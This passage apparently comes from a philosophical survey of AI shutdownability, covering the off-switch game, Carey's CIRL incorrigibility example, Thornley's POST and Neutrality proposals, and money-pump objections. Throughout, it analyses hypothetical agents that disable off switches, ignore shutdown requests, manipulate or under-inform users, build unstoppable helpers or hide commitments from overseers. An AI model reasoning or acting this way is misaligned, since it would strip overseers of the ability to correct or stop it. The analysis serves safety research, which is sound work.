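Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's answer. Information that takes no time or resources to get can't make an expected-utility maximiser foreseeably worse off, provided that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and remains free to choose afterwards. But deferring means giving up that freedom. With an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth about 39.7 to Rob, while listening to Alice and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. So an agent can want to know what people think and still refuse to let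 their answer decide.

### The cost of keeping the agent unsure

Designers could try to preserve deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.9, but they program the robot to believe the probability is 0.6, and the human errs 30 per cent of the time. The robot will then wait for the human, which at the true probability is worth 9 − 11 × 0.3 = 5.7, when acting would have been worth 7. If it couldn't reach the human, it would switch itself off and get 0 instead of 7.

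Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a model where the robot gets a noisy estimate of what a customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. Making it less certain strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually reduced the value it produced, more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that a completely uncertain robot couldn't identify a suitable action to propose.

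The main results of the off-switch game also require that the human loses nothing while the robot waits. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing this. The advantage of waiting over acting is 2 when the robot is 90 per cent sure that its action is good, but only 0.2 when it is 99 per cent sure. At 99 per cent, the robot would do better to act without asking if the delay lost the human more than 0.2.

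An agent that works for someone for a long time will normally become more certain of what she wants. As it does, it moves down the table above and tolerates fewer mistakes from her. In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn her preferences from those sources, and then decide for itself.

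Losing deference in this way does little harm if the agent has correctly learned what the person wants, because it will then mostly do what the person would have approved. The loss is much more serious if the agent has become confident but is wrong.

### When the agent starts with the wrong beliefs

CIRL is attractive partly because designers don't have to write down a correct reward function. But they do have to give the agent a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the preferences the human might have before it sees any evidence. Neth argues that the prior is presumably as hard to get right as the reward function, and that whether the agent defers to a fallible human depends on it. An agent with a strange prior might be confident that people would accept a fix for climate change that permanently turned the sky orange. Given that belief, it could rationally go ahead without asking.

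*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can do this. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, so the agent uses 2 + 52θ instead and calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

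The faulty agent is still unsure about θ, but it believes the risky action is better than the safe one whatever θ is, so nothing the human does can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the agent. Giving her an off-switch makes no difference, because the agent treats her order to shut down as evidence about θ and believes it should carry on whatever θ is.

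Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the agent to obey any shutdown order. The human can ask for the safe action and, if the agent takes the risky one anyway, order it to shut down. She gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can avoid the situation in which she could give that order, it will, and the expected value is negative again.

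Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a correctly working agent shuts itself down, so the human gets nothing. In a simple version of utility indifference, an agent that is shut down at the button gets the reward it would have expected from carrying on from there. A faulty agent then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would take some effort, but not if avoiding it would bring a small gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

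Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues for an agent to check its beliefs against the human's behaviour. The agent obeys every order for a trial period and tests whether its model predicts those orders. If the model fails, the agent goes on obeying permanently. But an agent that can't tell two actions apart can still pass this test. If the human always orders the better action, the agent records a correct prediction each time, yet after the trial it could always perform the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the agent would then ignore shutdown orders.

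Even if an agent has correct beliefs and the human is rational, the agent may not be able to learn what the human wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what an agent can infer from watching a person and connects this limit with incorrigibility. Suppose an agent is trying to work out whether someone wants only tea or would be equally happy with coffee, and it starts out considering the two equally likely. If it sees her make tea, it should be only two-thirds sure that she wants only tea, because a person who liked both equally would also have made tea half the time. Making her choices more rational wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

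Carey concludes that a shutdown button should be a last resort that works when other parts of the system have failed. Some part of the agent has to function correctly, but that part should be as small as possible. Carey recommends a separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, which overrides the agent's actions. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if its reward function and prior are wrong. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within CIRL but doesn't construct one.

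### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that an agent may act without deferring to the human, even when the human is perfectly rational and the two share the same interests.

In their main example, an agent is helping someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the agent doesn't. The agent knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

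| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks before running the code, the human must decide knowing only which version she has. She refuses if she has version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agrees if she has version 2.0, where the average is +2. The expected payoff is 1. They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The payoffs in the four cases are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75.

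One remedy is to let the agent tell her which code it has. If it can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without any loss, and in this example the expected payoff rises to 2. But improving communication only partly can make the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which letting the agent send one more message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

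Giving the human more information can also make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent's best policy is to always ask if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the agent does better to run one type of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she makes fewer of the decisions. With the new information, the two can run the code in a better set of cases, but only if the agent acts without asking in some of them.

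In these examples the human gains from the agent's independence, at least by the model's payoffs. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, and that designers might reasonably accept a lower payoff to keep an agent that defers. They also leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

Carey and Everitt make a related distinction between agents that people can control and agents that merely act in people's interest. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user's decision about whether to end the conversation and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it has worked out what the user really wants. Such an agent is beneficial only while it is right about what the user wants, and nobody could correct it by giving it instructions.

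An agent might also try to keep people less informed. Garber and colleagues consider a human who infers nothing from the fact that the agent has asked. In the file example, she wouldn't realize that a question from the agent means the code is modern. Giving such a person more information can lower the expected payoff, so an agent that could choose what she sees might do better by showing her less.

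### Agents that avoid information

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Thornley's First Theorem doesn't make this assumption, so it applies to agents that the proposed remedy leaves out.

Neth gives the example of agents that put extra weight on their worst outcomes, as Lara Buchak's theory permits. These agents give extra weight to the chance that evidence will mislead them into choosing badly, so they can prefer not to learn something even when learning it is free. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also avoid information. Designers could choose not to build such agents, but Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk in these ways and may want the agents acting for them to be too.

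Even an expected-utility maximiser might refuse information if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Real agents should have some doubt about this, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so they will have to approximate it, and because any physical system can malfunction. Neth argues that if an agent has any non-zero chance of updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information.

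None of this shows that agents would often refuse to defer. Neth disputes the claim that uncertainty makes deference provable. A proof that assumes ideal reasoning and perfect access to human preferences may not apply to any agent people build, while weaker assumptions may not prove anything useful. Neth also sees no good reason to expect failures to be extremely rare, and a single failure could be irreversible.

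### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad objects to Thornley's First Theorem on the grounds that a request to shut down could reverse an agent's preferences. His objection draws on the idea behind the off-switch game. In his version of the model, people can ask the agent to shut down before it chooses whether to prevent a button press. The agent then has two possible reasons to comply.

An agent might prefer to shut down when asked for two reasons. First, the request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, because people are more likely to ask when it is. The agent should therefore expect worse results from continuing, and it may come to prefer shutdown without caring whether it has interfered with its button. Second, the agent may care about human wishes for their own sake. It would then rather comply with a request than defy it, which violates Indifference to Attempted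 Button Manipulation.

Whether a shutdown request changes the agent's decision depends on the same numbers as before. Suppose again that the agent is 90 per cent sure its action is worth +10 and otherwise expects −20. If people make the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, a request lowers the agent's confidence to 50 per cent and the expected value of continuing from 7 to −5, so it shuts down. If they are wrong 20 per cent of the time, its confidence falls only to 69 per cent and continuing is still worth about 0.8, so it ignores the request. The agent starts ignoring requests at the same human error rate as before, about 18 per cent. An agent that treats requests purely as evidence obeys them in the same cases in which it would have deferred, so misplaced confidence and faulty priors affect this argument too.

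Thorstad argues that many agents would want to shut down after a credible warning of catastrophe, because a catastrophe would be so bad. This is plausible if the agent took the danger seriously before the warning. Suppose an action is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000,000 if it causes a catastrophe. An agent that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million will obey a shutdown request if people mistakenly make one for fewer than about 9 per cent of safe actions. If it puts the chance at one in a billion, the limit falls to about 0.01 per cent. Thorstad also lets people express how concerned they are, which helps because they would seldom make an emphatic request by mistake.

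Caring about human wishes can lead an agent to shut down even when the request is weak evidence that it should. In the case where continuing was worth about 0.8, an agent that counted defiance as a loss of 1 would shut down. It could still prevent people from making the request, but valuing the information in their requests would give it a reason to let them ask, as long as it considered them reliable enough.

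Thornley doubts that developers can count on either kind of concern, for two reasons. He has doubts about alignment in general, mainly because an agent can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards. He also doubts that a trained aversion to manipulating the button would be reliable.

Thorstad replies that these are doubts about whether agents will always do what people want. He considers it a much stronger claim that an agent would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically told it not to. His dog doesn't always do what he wants, he says, "but he will not eat me." He adds that developers would need to train a specific aversion to button manipulation only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop.

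Thorstad is right that the First Theorem doesn't supply this stronger claim, but the two philosophers are asking different questions. Thorstad asks whether the theorem supports arguments that AI threatens human survival, and for that purpose it is enough to point out a missing premise. Someone building an agent needs positive reason to think it will defer, not just the absence of an argument that it won't, particularly because the shutdown button is there for cases in which training has gone wrong.

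To make the stronger claim, Thornley's side would have to explain how training could produce an agent that understands an emphatic request and disregards it, and how likely that is. Thorstad's side would have to show that concern for human wishes tends to persist when other parts of training fail, and that it restrains the agent before anyone has made a request. The failure that makes an agent dangerous and the failure that makes it ignore an order to shut down may well not be independent. In Carey's example, the same sign error causes both.

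## Having no preference between longer and shorter operation

An agent that defers because it is unsure what people want may stop deferring once it has learned the wrong thing. Thornley's own proposal is meant to work even then. He wants developers to train agents that have no preference about how long they run before shutdown but still have preferences about what they achieve in that time. Such agents violate Completeness, which the Second and Third Theorems assume. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) derives how they would behave. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a game in which a machine assists a person, as in CIRL.

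### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley calls his condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent satisfies it if

1. it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
2. it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Under POST, the fact-discovering agent keeps all 15 preferences among the short runs in one row of the table and all 15 among the long runs in the other. For example, it still prefers four facts to three when both runs end at the same moment. But it has no preference in any of the 36 pairs that match a short run with a long one. Under the Second Theorem, an agent with complete preferences could lack a preference in at most six of those pairs.

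The difference comes from preferential gaps. An agent indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run would prefer the long run if the long run offered a fourth. A POST-agent has a preferential gap between the two runs, so it still has no preference when the long run offers four facts, or even five thousand.

Ordinary preferential gaps are smaller than a POST-agent's. A large enough raise would settle a person's choice between accounting and clowning, but no improvement or worsening of either option would give a POST-agent a preference between longer and shorter operation. Thornley sees no reason why preferential gaps should have a maximum size.

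POST also blocks the Third Theorem without making the agent impatient. A POST-agent can still prefer 101 facts later to 50 now. But the earlier argument relied on the agent being indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and the shorter ⟨50, shutdown⟩. A POST-agent has a preferential gap between them instead, so the argument can't extend its preferences between trajectories of the same length to trajectories of different lengths.

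### From trajectories to lotteries

Thornley extends the condition to lotteries because agents usually choose between them. He calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of early shutdown and one with a 10 per cent chance are same-length if late shutdown is the only other possible outcome in both. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL) if it has no preference between any two lotteries that are not same-length.

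Thornley thinks developers could train for POSL directly, but he also derives it from POST and three further conditions:

- Negative Dominance: if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers some trajectory that X could produce to some trajectory that Y could produce.
- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never form a circle.
- Non-Arbitrariness: suppose the agent has a preference between any two lotteries whose lengths partly overlap. Then, for some ε above zero, it prefers F to G whenever it prefers F's trajectory to G's with probability at least 1 − ε and never prefers G's to F's.

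If two lotteries share no trajectory lengths, POST implies that the agent has no preference between any trajectory of one and any trajectory of the other. Negative Dominance then implies that the agent has no preference between the lotteries.

The argument is longer for lotteries whose possible run lengths partly overlap. The following options adapt Thornley's example to the fact-discovering agent. The three states are equally likely, and each cell gives the number of facts discovered and the length of the run.

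| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, short | 3, short | 3, short |
| B | 2, short | 2, short | 5, long |
| C | 1, short | 4, long | 4, long |
| D | 3, long | 3, long | 3, long |
| E | 5, short | 2, long | 2, long |
| F | 4, short | 4, short | 1, long |

A gives a better result than B in states 1 and 2. In state 3, the two results differ in length of operation, so the agent has no preference between them. If the agent had any preference between partly overlapping lotteries, and ε were at least one-third, it would prefer A to B by Non-Arbitrariness. By the same comparison, it would prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. This cycle would violate Acyclicity, so the agent has no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. Thornley covers smaller values of ε by adding more states.

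A POST-agent would choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown if one option guaranteed an early shutdown and the other a late one. Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces this choice, because it gives at least a little probability to the same lengths whatever it does. If it gave a length zero probability, no evidence could change its mind, and it would bet against that length on any terms. Allowing shutdown might mean a 99 per cent chance of stopping early and resisting it might mean a 1 per cent chance, but these are same-length lotteries, so the agent can prefer one to the other.

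This reply assumes that the agent never rounds a tiny probability down to zero. An agent that reasons approximately might treat disabling the button as ruling out an early shutdown. POSL would then give the agent no preference between disabling the button and leaving it alone, so the agent might sometimes disable it.

### Why the agent won't pay to change how long it runs

Thornley next needs the condition that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. He calls this If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). For example, suppose an ice cream shop chooses your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours. If the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, you will decline.

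The exact condition applies to two lotteries. Lottery X gives X₁, X₂, … Xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, and lottery Y gives Y₁, Y₂, … Yₙ with probabilities q₁, q₂, … qₙ, where all the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent has no preference between any two of the Xs, weakly prefers each Xᵢ to the corresponding Yᵢ, and strictly prefers at least one Xᵢ to its Yᵢ, then it prefers X to Y.

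Thornley argues that violating ILPACS would be strange. If you prefer some flavours to others, you have no reason to let the wheel decide, and if you don't, you have no reason to pay to bias it. He also expects ordinary training to teach agents to satisfy the condition. A coffee-fetching agent can pick at random between two identical cups without penalty, but it will get a lower reward if it spends its user's money on bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup more often.

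The argument from training is weaker for shutdown. People don't care which of two identical cups they get, but they may well want the longer run, because it produces more facts. Rewarding the agent for the total number of facts would then encourage it to give up a little to run longer. Developers who relied on ILPACS would have to make sure the rest of training didn't teach the opposite.

Together, POSL and ILPACS imply Neutrality. Stated exactly, the agent reliably chooses X over Y if

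1. X and Y are same-length lotteries,
2. the agent weakly prefers what X gives to what Y gives at every possible length, and
3. it strictly prefers what X gives at one or more of those lengths.

The proof treats each lottery as a mixture of runs of different lengths. POSL implies that the agent has no preference between a lottery's shorter and longer runs. If lottery X is at least as good as lottery Y at every length and better at one, then X and Y meet the conditions of ILPACS, and the agent prefers X whatever the probability of each length. Thornley had earlier called a similar condition Timestep Dominance.

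### Leaving the button alone

Suppose the fact-discovering agent can leave its button alone or spend some of its time making an early press less likely.

| Action | Facts if shutdown is early | Facts if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Resist | 1 | 9 | 0.95 | 8.6 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of facts resists, because it then expects 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.6 facts, compared with 6 for leaving the button alone. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length of operation. Resisting yields one fact fewer whether shutdown is early or late, so the agent leaves the button alone. It would do the same if resisting lost only a hundredth of a fact and made a late shutdown almost certain. It also won't give up facts to make an early shutdown more likely.

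In the First Theorem's shutdown-influencing states, interfering has no downside, so an agent with no preference about shutdown has no reason to choose Leave over the other options. Any downside to interfering would give the agent a reason to choose Leave.

Thornley adds Maximality to cover choices with more than two options. An agent that satisfies Maximality never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the rest. An agent that satisfies both Neutrality and Maximality never resists shutdown when Resisting Shutdown is Costly. That condition holds when, for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is a same-length lottery that the agent likes at least as much at every length and more at some length.

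Thornley thinks that an agent with no preference between longer and shorter operation would not resist shutdown in almost all situations, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its task. It might still resist by accident. For example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

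If resisting shutdown had no downside, a neutral agent would have no preference about whether to resist and might do so at random. Developers can reduce this risk by giving resistance a downside. They could train the agent to dislike resisting. Thornley doubts this would be reliable as the main safeguard, but even a weak aversion helps with a neutral agent, because the agent gains nothing by resisting. The aversion may have gaps, though, and fail to cover some methods of resisting that have no other downside. People could also pledge to stop trading with any agent they catch resisting.

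### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality alone doesn't determine what an agent should do in many ordinary choices. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes money for its user can exploit an opportunity now or invest. Exploiting brings in $1 whether shutdown comes early or late. Investing brings in nothing if shutdown is early and $3 if it is late. Each action earns more than the other at one of the two shutdown times, so Neutrality doesn't settle which to choose, even if the chance of early shutdown is only 1 per cent.

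A useful agent should invest. To guarantee this, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from Neutrality and four further assumptions:

- For each length l, the agent's preferences over lotteries that give only runs of that length satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity). A utility function uₗ can therefore represent them.
- The Ramsey Yardstick, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, sets the scale of each utility function relative to the others. Going from a worse short run to a better one counts as much as going from a worse long run to a better one exactly when the agent is indifferent between two coin tosses. One toss gives the better short run or the worse long run, and the other gives the worse short run or the better long run. The same test applies to any two lengths.
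- Transitivity holds for all lotteries.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries holds in a new form. If X and Y give each length the same probability, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent between pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z, for any lottery Z and probability p.

Write Xₗ for what X gives if the run has length l. For any same-length lotteries X and Y with finitely many possible lengths, a Neutrality+ agent chooses X over Y if

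Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ),

where each sum runs over the possible lengths. An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, which its action can change. A Neutrality+ agent leaves those probabilities out, although it still uses probabilities to work out how good a lottery is at each length.

Suppose each extra dollar has a utility of 1 at either length. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. In the button example, leaving the button alone scores 2 + 10 = 12 and resisting scores 1 + 9 = 10, so the agent doesn't resist.

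The investment example also shows how the proof works. Investing is worth (0, 3), with the early result first, and exploiting is worth (1, 1). Take a lottery A worth (0, 2.5), in which both lengths are equally likely. By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to A. Now take 1.25 from A's late result and add it to the early one, which gives A* = (1.25, 1.25). By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between A and A*. And because A* is better than exploiting at both lengths, the agent prefers A* to exploiting. So

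Invest ≻ A ~ A* ≻ Exploit,

and by Transitivity the agent prefers to invest. With more lengths, the proof shifts utility between two of them at a time, and the last assumption on the list allows it to do so without disturbing the others.

### Choosing the weights

The scales act as fixed weights on the possible lengths, and poor weights can make the agent less useful. Suppose investing returned $1.90 instead of $3. With equal scales, the agent would exploit, because 1 + 1 is more than 0 + 1.9. But if late shutdown is 99 per cent likely, investing returns about $1.88 on average, while exploiting returns only $1. Designers could avoid this by making a dollar in a short run count 1/99 as much as a dollar in a long run.

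Thornley explains that trainers can make the agent act as if the possible lengths of operation had any probabilities they choose. These weights don't change when the agent interferes with its shutdown button, so they give it no reason to interfere. But they also don't change when people start pressing the button more often. An agent trained to treat early shutdown as rare would keep making long-term investments after early shutdown had become common, unless someone retrained it.

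This resembles the designs described earlier that plan as if the chance of a press were fixed. Thornley points out that his agents don't need a false belief about their influence over shutdown. They can know they could prevent it, but knowing this doesn't affect their choice. He also sees an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's designs, which behave as if shutdown will never happen. A Neutrality+ agent gives the short runs some weight, so it has a reason to make sure they go well.

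### When ignoring the odds is a mistake

A neutral agent may also ignore the odds of shutdown when people would want it to consider them. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will make another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Early shutdown is 99 per cent likely if it steals and 1 per cent likely if it earns the money legally. Stealing brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals, and its user gets $3 on average instead of $100.

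Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone asks for $10 to protect your car's windshield. Thornley replies that it makes sense to pay because you would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep your money and have a broken one. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a long run over a short one, so it isn't failing to get what it wants.

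That defends the agent's rationality but not its usefulness, because the user does have a preference between $3 and $100. Thornley acknowledges this drawback but replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to care about breaking the law. If retraining lowers the value of stealing from 2 to 0, working becomes better at both lengths of operation. This remedy works for mistakes that people notice in time and can repair.

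Neutral agents can still be careful about other dangers. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car has not been shut down in this sense. In his example, a robot with a scheduled shutdown can cross a busy road at once, with an even chance of earning 4 or nothing, or wait and earn 3 for certain. Shutdown comes at the same time either way, so the robot compares expected values of 2 and 3, and waits.

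A more serious problem arises when an agent can learn about itself from having survived. Suppose allowing shutdown yields one paperclip if shutdown is early and three if it is late, while resisting yields none if it is early and ten if it is late. The late payoff from resisting is high because an agent that has resisted and survived can conclude that it is powerful, and so expects to make more paperclips. Resisting is then no longer worse at every length, and with equal scales a Neutrality+ agent would resist, because 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3.

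Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice. An agent that allows shutdown but keeps running also learns something good, that people are willing to let it work. He adds that surviving after a low-effort attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one, so the agent should prefer the low-effort attempt. In his example, that attempt raises the chance of continuing to run only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This is reassuring if low-effort attempts usually fail, but a very capable agent might have one that usually works.

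### Trades that leave the agent worse off

A common argument for Completeness is that agents without it can be exploited through a series of trades, known as a money pump. Suppose the fact-discovering agent has a long run with four facts. A trader offers it a short run with three facts in exchange, and the agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers a long run with three facts in exchange for the short run, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it has lost a fact, even though it never swapped a run for one it liked less.

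The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended Completeness with an argument of this general kind, and Thornley cites objections by Adam Bales and others. If the argument succeeded, it would threaten both halves of the proposal. An agent that anyone could cheat wouldn't be very useful, and one that noticed it could be cheated might complete its preferences to prevent it.

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes between losses that an agent's preferences force on it and losses they merely permit. The trades above lead to a permitted loss, since the agent could have refused either one. Petersen proves that an agent that knows what each choice leads to can't be forced into a sure loss, even if it never looks ahead, as long as no circle in its preferences contains a strict preference. This condition doesn't require the agent's preferences to be transitive.

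To avoid the permitted losses as well, the agent needs a rule for choosing between options when it has no preference. Petersen proposes Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and rules out any that were strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. In the example, it can accept the first trade and keep the short run, but it won't then take the long run with three facts, because it could have kept the long run with four. The rule only restricts choices the agent would otherwise make freely, so it never makes the agent choose something it disprefers.

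How well this works depends on how the agent plans:

| Method | What the agent does | When Petersen's rule prevents the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Naive choice | Picks the best plan at each step and reconsiders at the next | If the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated choice | Predicts its own later choices and works backwards, considering each way it might break a tie | Even if that chance does depend on the agent's later plans |
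| Resolute choice | Picks a plan at the start and keeps to it, even against its later preferences | By construction, since it never carries out a plan that was worse from the start |

The restriction on naive choice matters for shutdown because people may decide whether to press the button partly based on what they expect the agent to do afterwards, and the restriction excludes that dependence. Sophisticated choice avoids this limitation but requires the agent to predict its own decisions. Resolute choice requires the agent to keep a commitment that it may later prefer to break. All three require the agent to consider plans beyond the next step.

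Thornley's argument about same-length lotteries makes this money pump less worrying. Nobody could offer a competent agent a run of guaranteed length, so every trade would be between same-length lotteries. Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over these, so a trader would have no preference gaps to exploit. The gaps between different lengths affect the agent's behavior indirectly. Developers create them by giving the agent choices between different lengths in training, and as a result it later ignores how likely each length is.

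### Would the agent complete its own preferences?

An agent that follows Petersen's rule reliably keeps its short run with three facts when someone offers to swap it for a long run with three facts. By Thornley's behavioural test, this looks like a preference. If enough choices had this effect, the agent might come to act as though its preferences were complete.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them by committing themselves in advance or modifying themselves. They compare such an agent to a market of smaller agents, which could make contracts with each other that would lead the market as a whole to act as if it had complete preferences.

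Petersen replies that we shouldn't confuse what an agent happens to choose with what it had to choose. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. Likewise, an agent that picks a plan arbitrarily and then follows it hasn't come to prefer that plan.

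He separately considers an agent that discovers options it hadn't thought of. If it only discovers new routes to the same outcomes, its choices between incomparable outcomes remain arbitrary. If it discovers new outcomes, some of those choices may become fixed, but never all. When there are no chance events and both preference and comparability are transitive, the number of outcomes that stay open to arbitrary choice is at least the number of groups of mutually comparable outcomes. The fact-discovering agent has two such groups, the short runs and the long runs, so the theorem guarantees an arbitrary choice only between the best short run and the best long run. That is one of the 36 pairs, though others might also stay open.

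Wentworth objects that what the agent does after choosing a plan matters for shutdown. Suppose it has no preference between a plan in which people press the button and one in which they don't. It might pick the second arbitrarily and then stop anybody from pressing the button. Petersen's distinction doesn't help, because the agent would still be resisting shutdown even though it made the choice arbitrarily.

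Neutrality offers a better answer than the mule. Suppose guarding the shutdown button uses up resources, and both lengths of operation remain possible whether or not the agent guards it. A plan that includes guarding the button is then worse at each length than an otherwise identical plan that doesn't, so the neutral agent rejects it. Wentworth's objection is strongest for an agent that thinks it can fully determine how long it operates, because it would then be choosing between lotteries with different possible lengths.

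### Agents that build other agents

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to build successors only if those successors would also obey shutdown commands. POST doesn't guarantee this. A neutral agent might build helpers simply to make more paperclips, and those helpers might resist shutdown.

Thornley replies that the easiest way for an artificial agent to build a helper is to copy itself, and the copies will be neutral too. To make a capable helper that wasn't neutral, it would have to change a copy's parameters without damaging the copy's abilities. That would probably require training, so the agent would have its own trouble making the new agent do what it wanted. Thornley also thinks people could watch for this more easily than for every possible form of shutdown resistance.

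Instead of training a helper, the agent could hand part of its work to one that somebody else had already built, and that helper might not be neutral. Neutrality concerns the length of the original agent's own run, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a helper that resists being shut down. If such a helper would find four extra facts however long the original agent runs, and an obedient one would find only three, the neutral agent would choose the helper that resists.

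It also matters whether the agent values what happens after its own shutdown. Thornley's examples count only what the agent achieves before then. An agent that also counted its helpers' later work could improve the outcome of an early shutdown by leaving behind helpers that nobody could stop. This wouldn't conflict with POST, because the original agent would still shut down at the same time.

### Managing the news

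Neutral agents can also make the same mistake as agents designed for utility indifference. They may arrange to be shut down after bad news, or to keep running after good news.

Thornley adapts the coin-toss example of Soares and colleagues. A money-making agent will earn $2 whichever way the coin lands. If the toss is unlucky, it will earn nothing more and shut down late. If the toss is lucky, it could earn another $3, but with an 80 per cent chance people will shut it down before it does. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that would cut this chance to 20 per cent.

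| Action | Average earnings if shutdown is early | Average earnings if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build the robot | $2 | $2.50 |
| Build it for nothing | $2 | $3.33 |
| Build it for $1 | $1 | $2.33 |

The robot makes lucky tosses a larger share of the cases in which shutdown is late, which raises the average for that length. If building the robot costs nothing, the neutral agent builds it. If it costs $1, building it is worse at both lengths, so the agent doesn't. With equal scales, a Neutrality+ agent would build the robot if it cost less than about 42 cents.

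The agent has to act before it learns the result of the toss. Once it has seen a lucky toss, spending resources to resist shutdown would make it worse off at each length of operation, so it doesn't resist. Before the toss, it can therefore prefer a plan that it would no longer choose afterwards. Neutral agents violate Independence for this reason, and Thornley notes that Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes money pumps for agents that violate it. Such an agent might change its own preferences to protect itself from these money pumps, and the new preferences could lead it to resist shutdown.

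Thornley thinks people can ensure that an agent has to give something up to make commitments or change its preferences. He also argues that a neutral agent would choose the method that requires it to give up the least, which will probably be one that people can see. In his example, the agent can build a robot secretly, with a 1 per cent chance of immediate shutdown, or openly, with a 99 per cent chance. Building it openly requires the agent to give up slightly less. The agent chooses that option because it won't give anything up to avoid shutdown, and people can then switch the agent off.

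The agent could still have a reason to hide what it was doing if people reacted in some other way, such as dismantling the robot but leaving the agent running. The agent would then lose the robot's benefits without any change in how long it operates. Whoever discovers such a commitment should therefore shut the agent down, not just undo its work.

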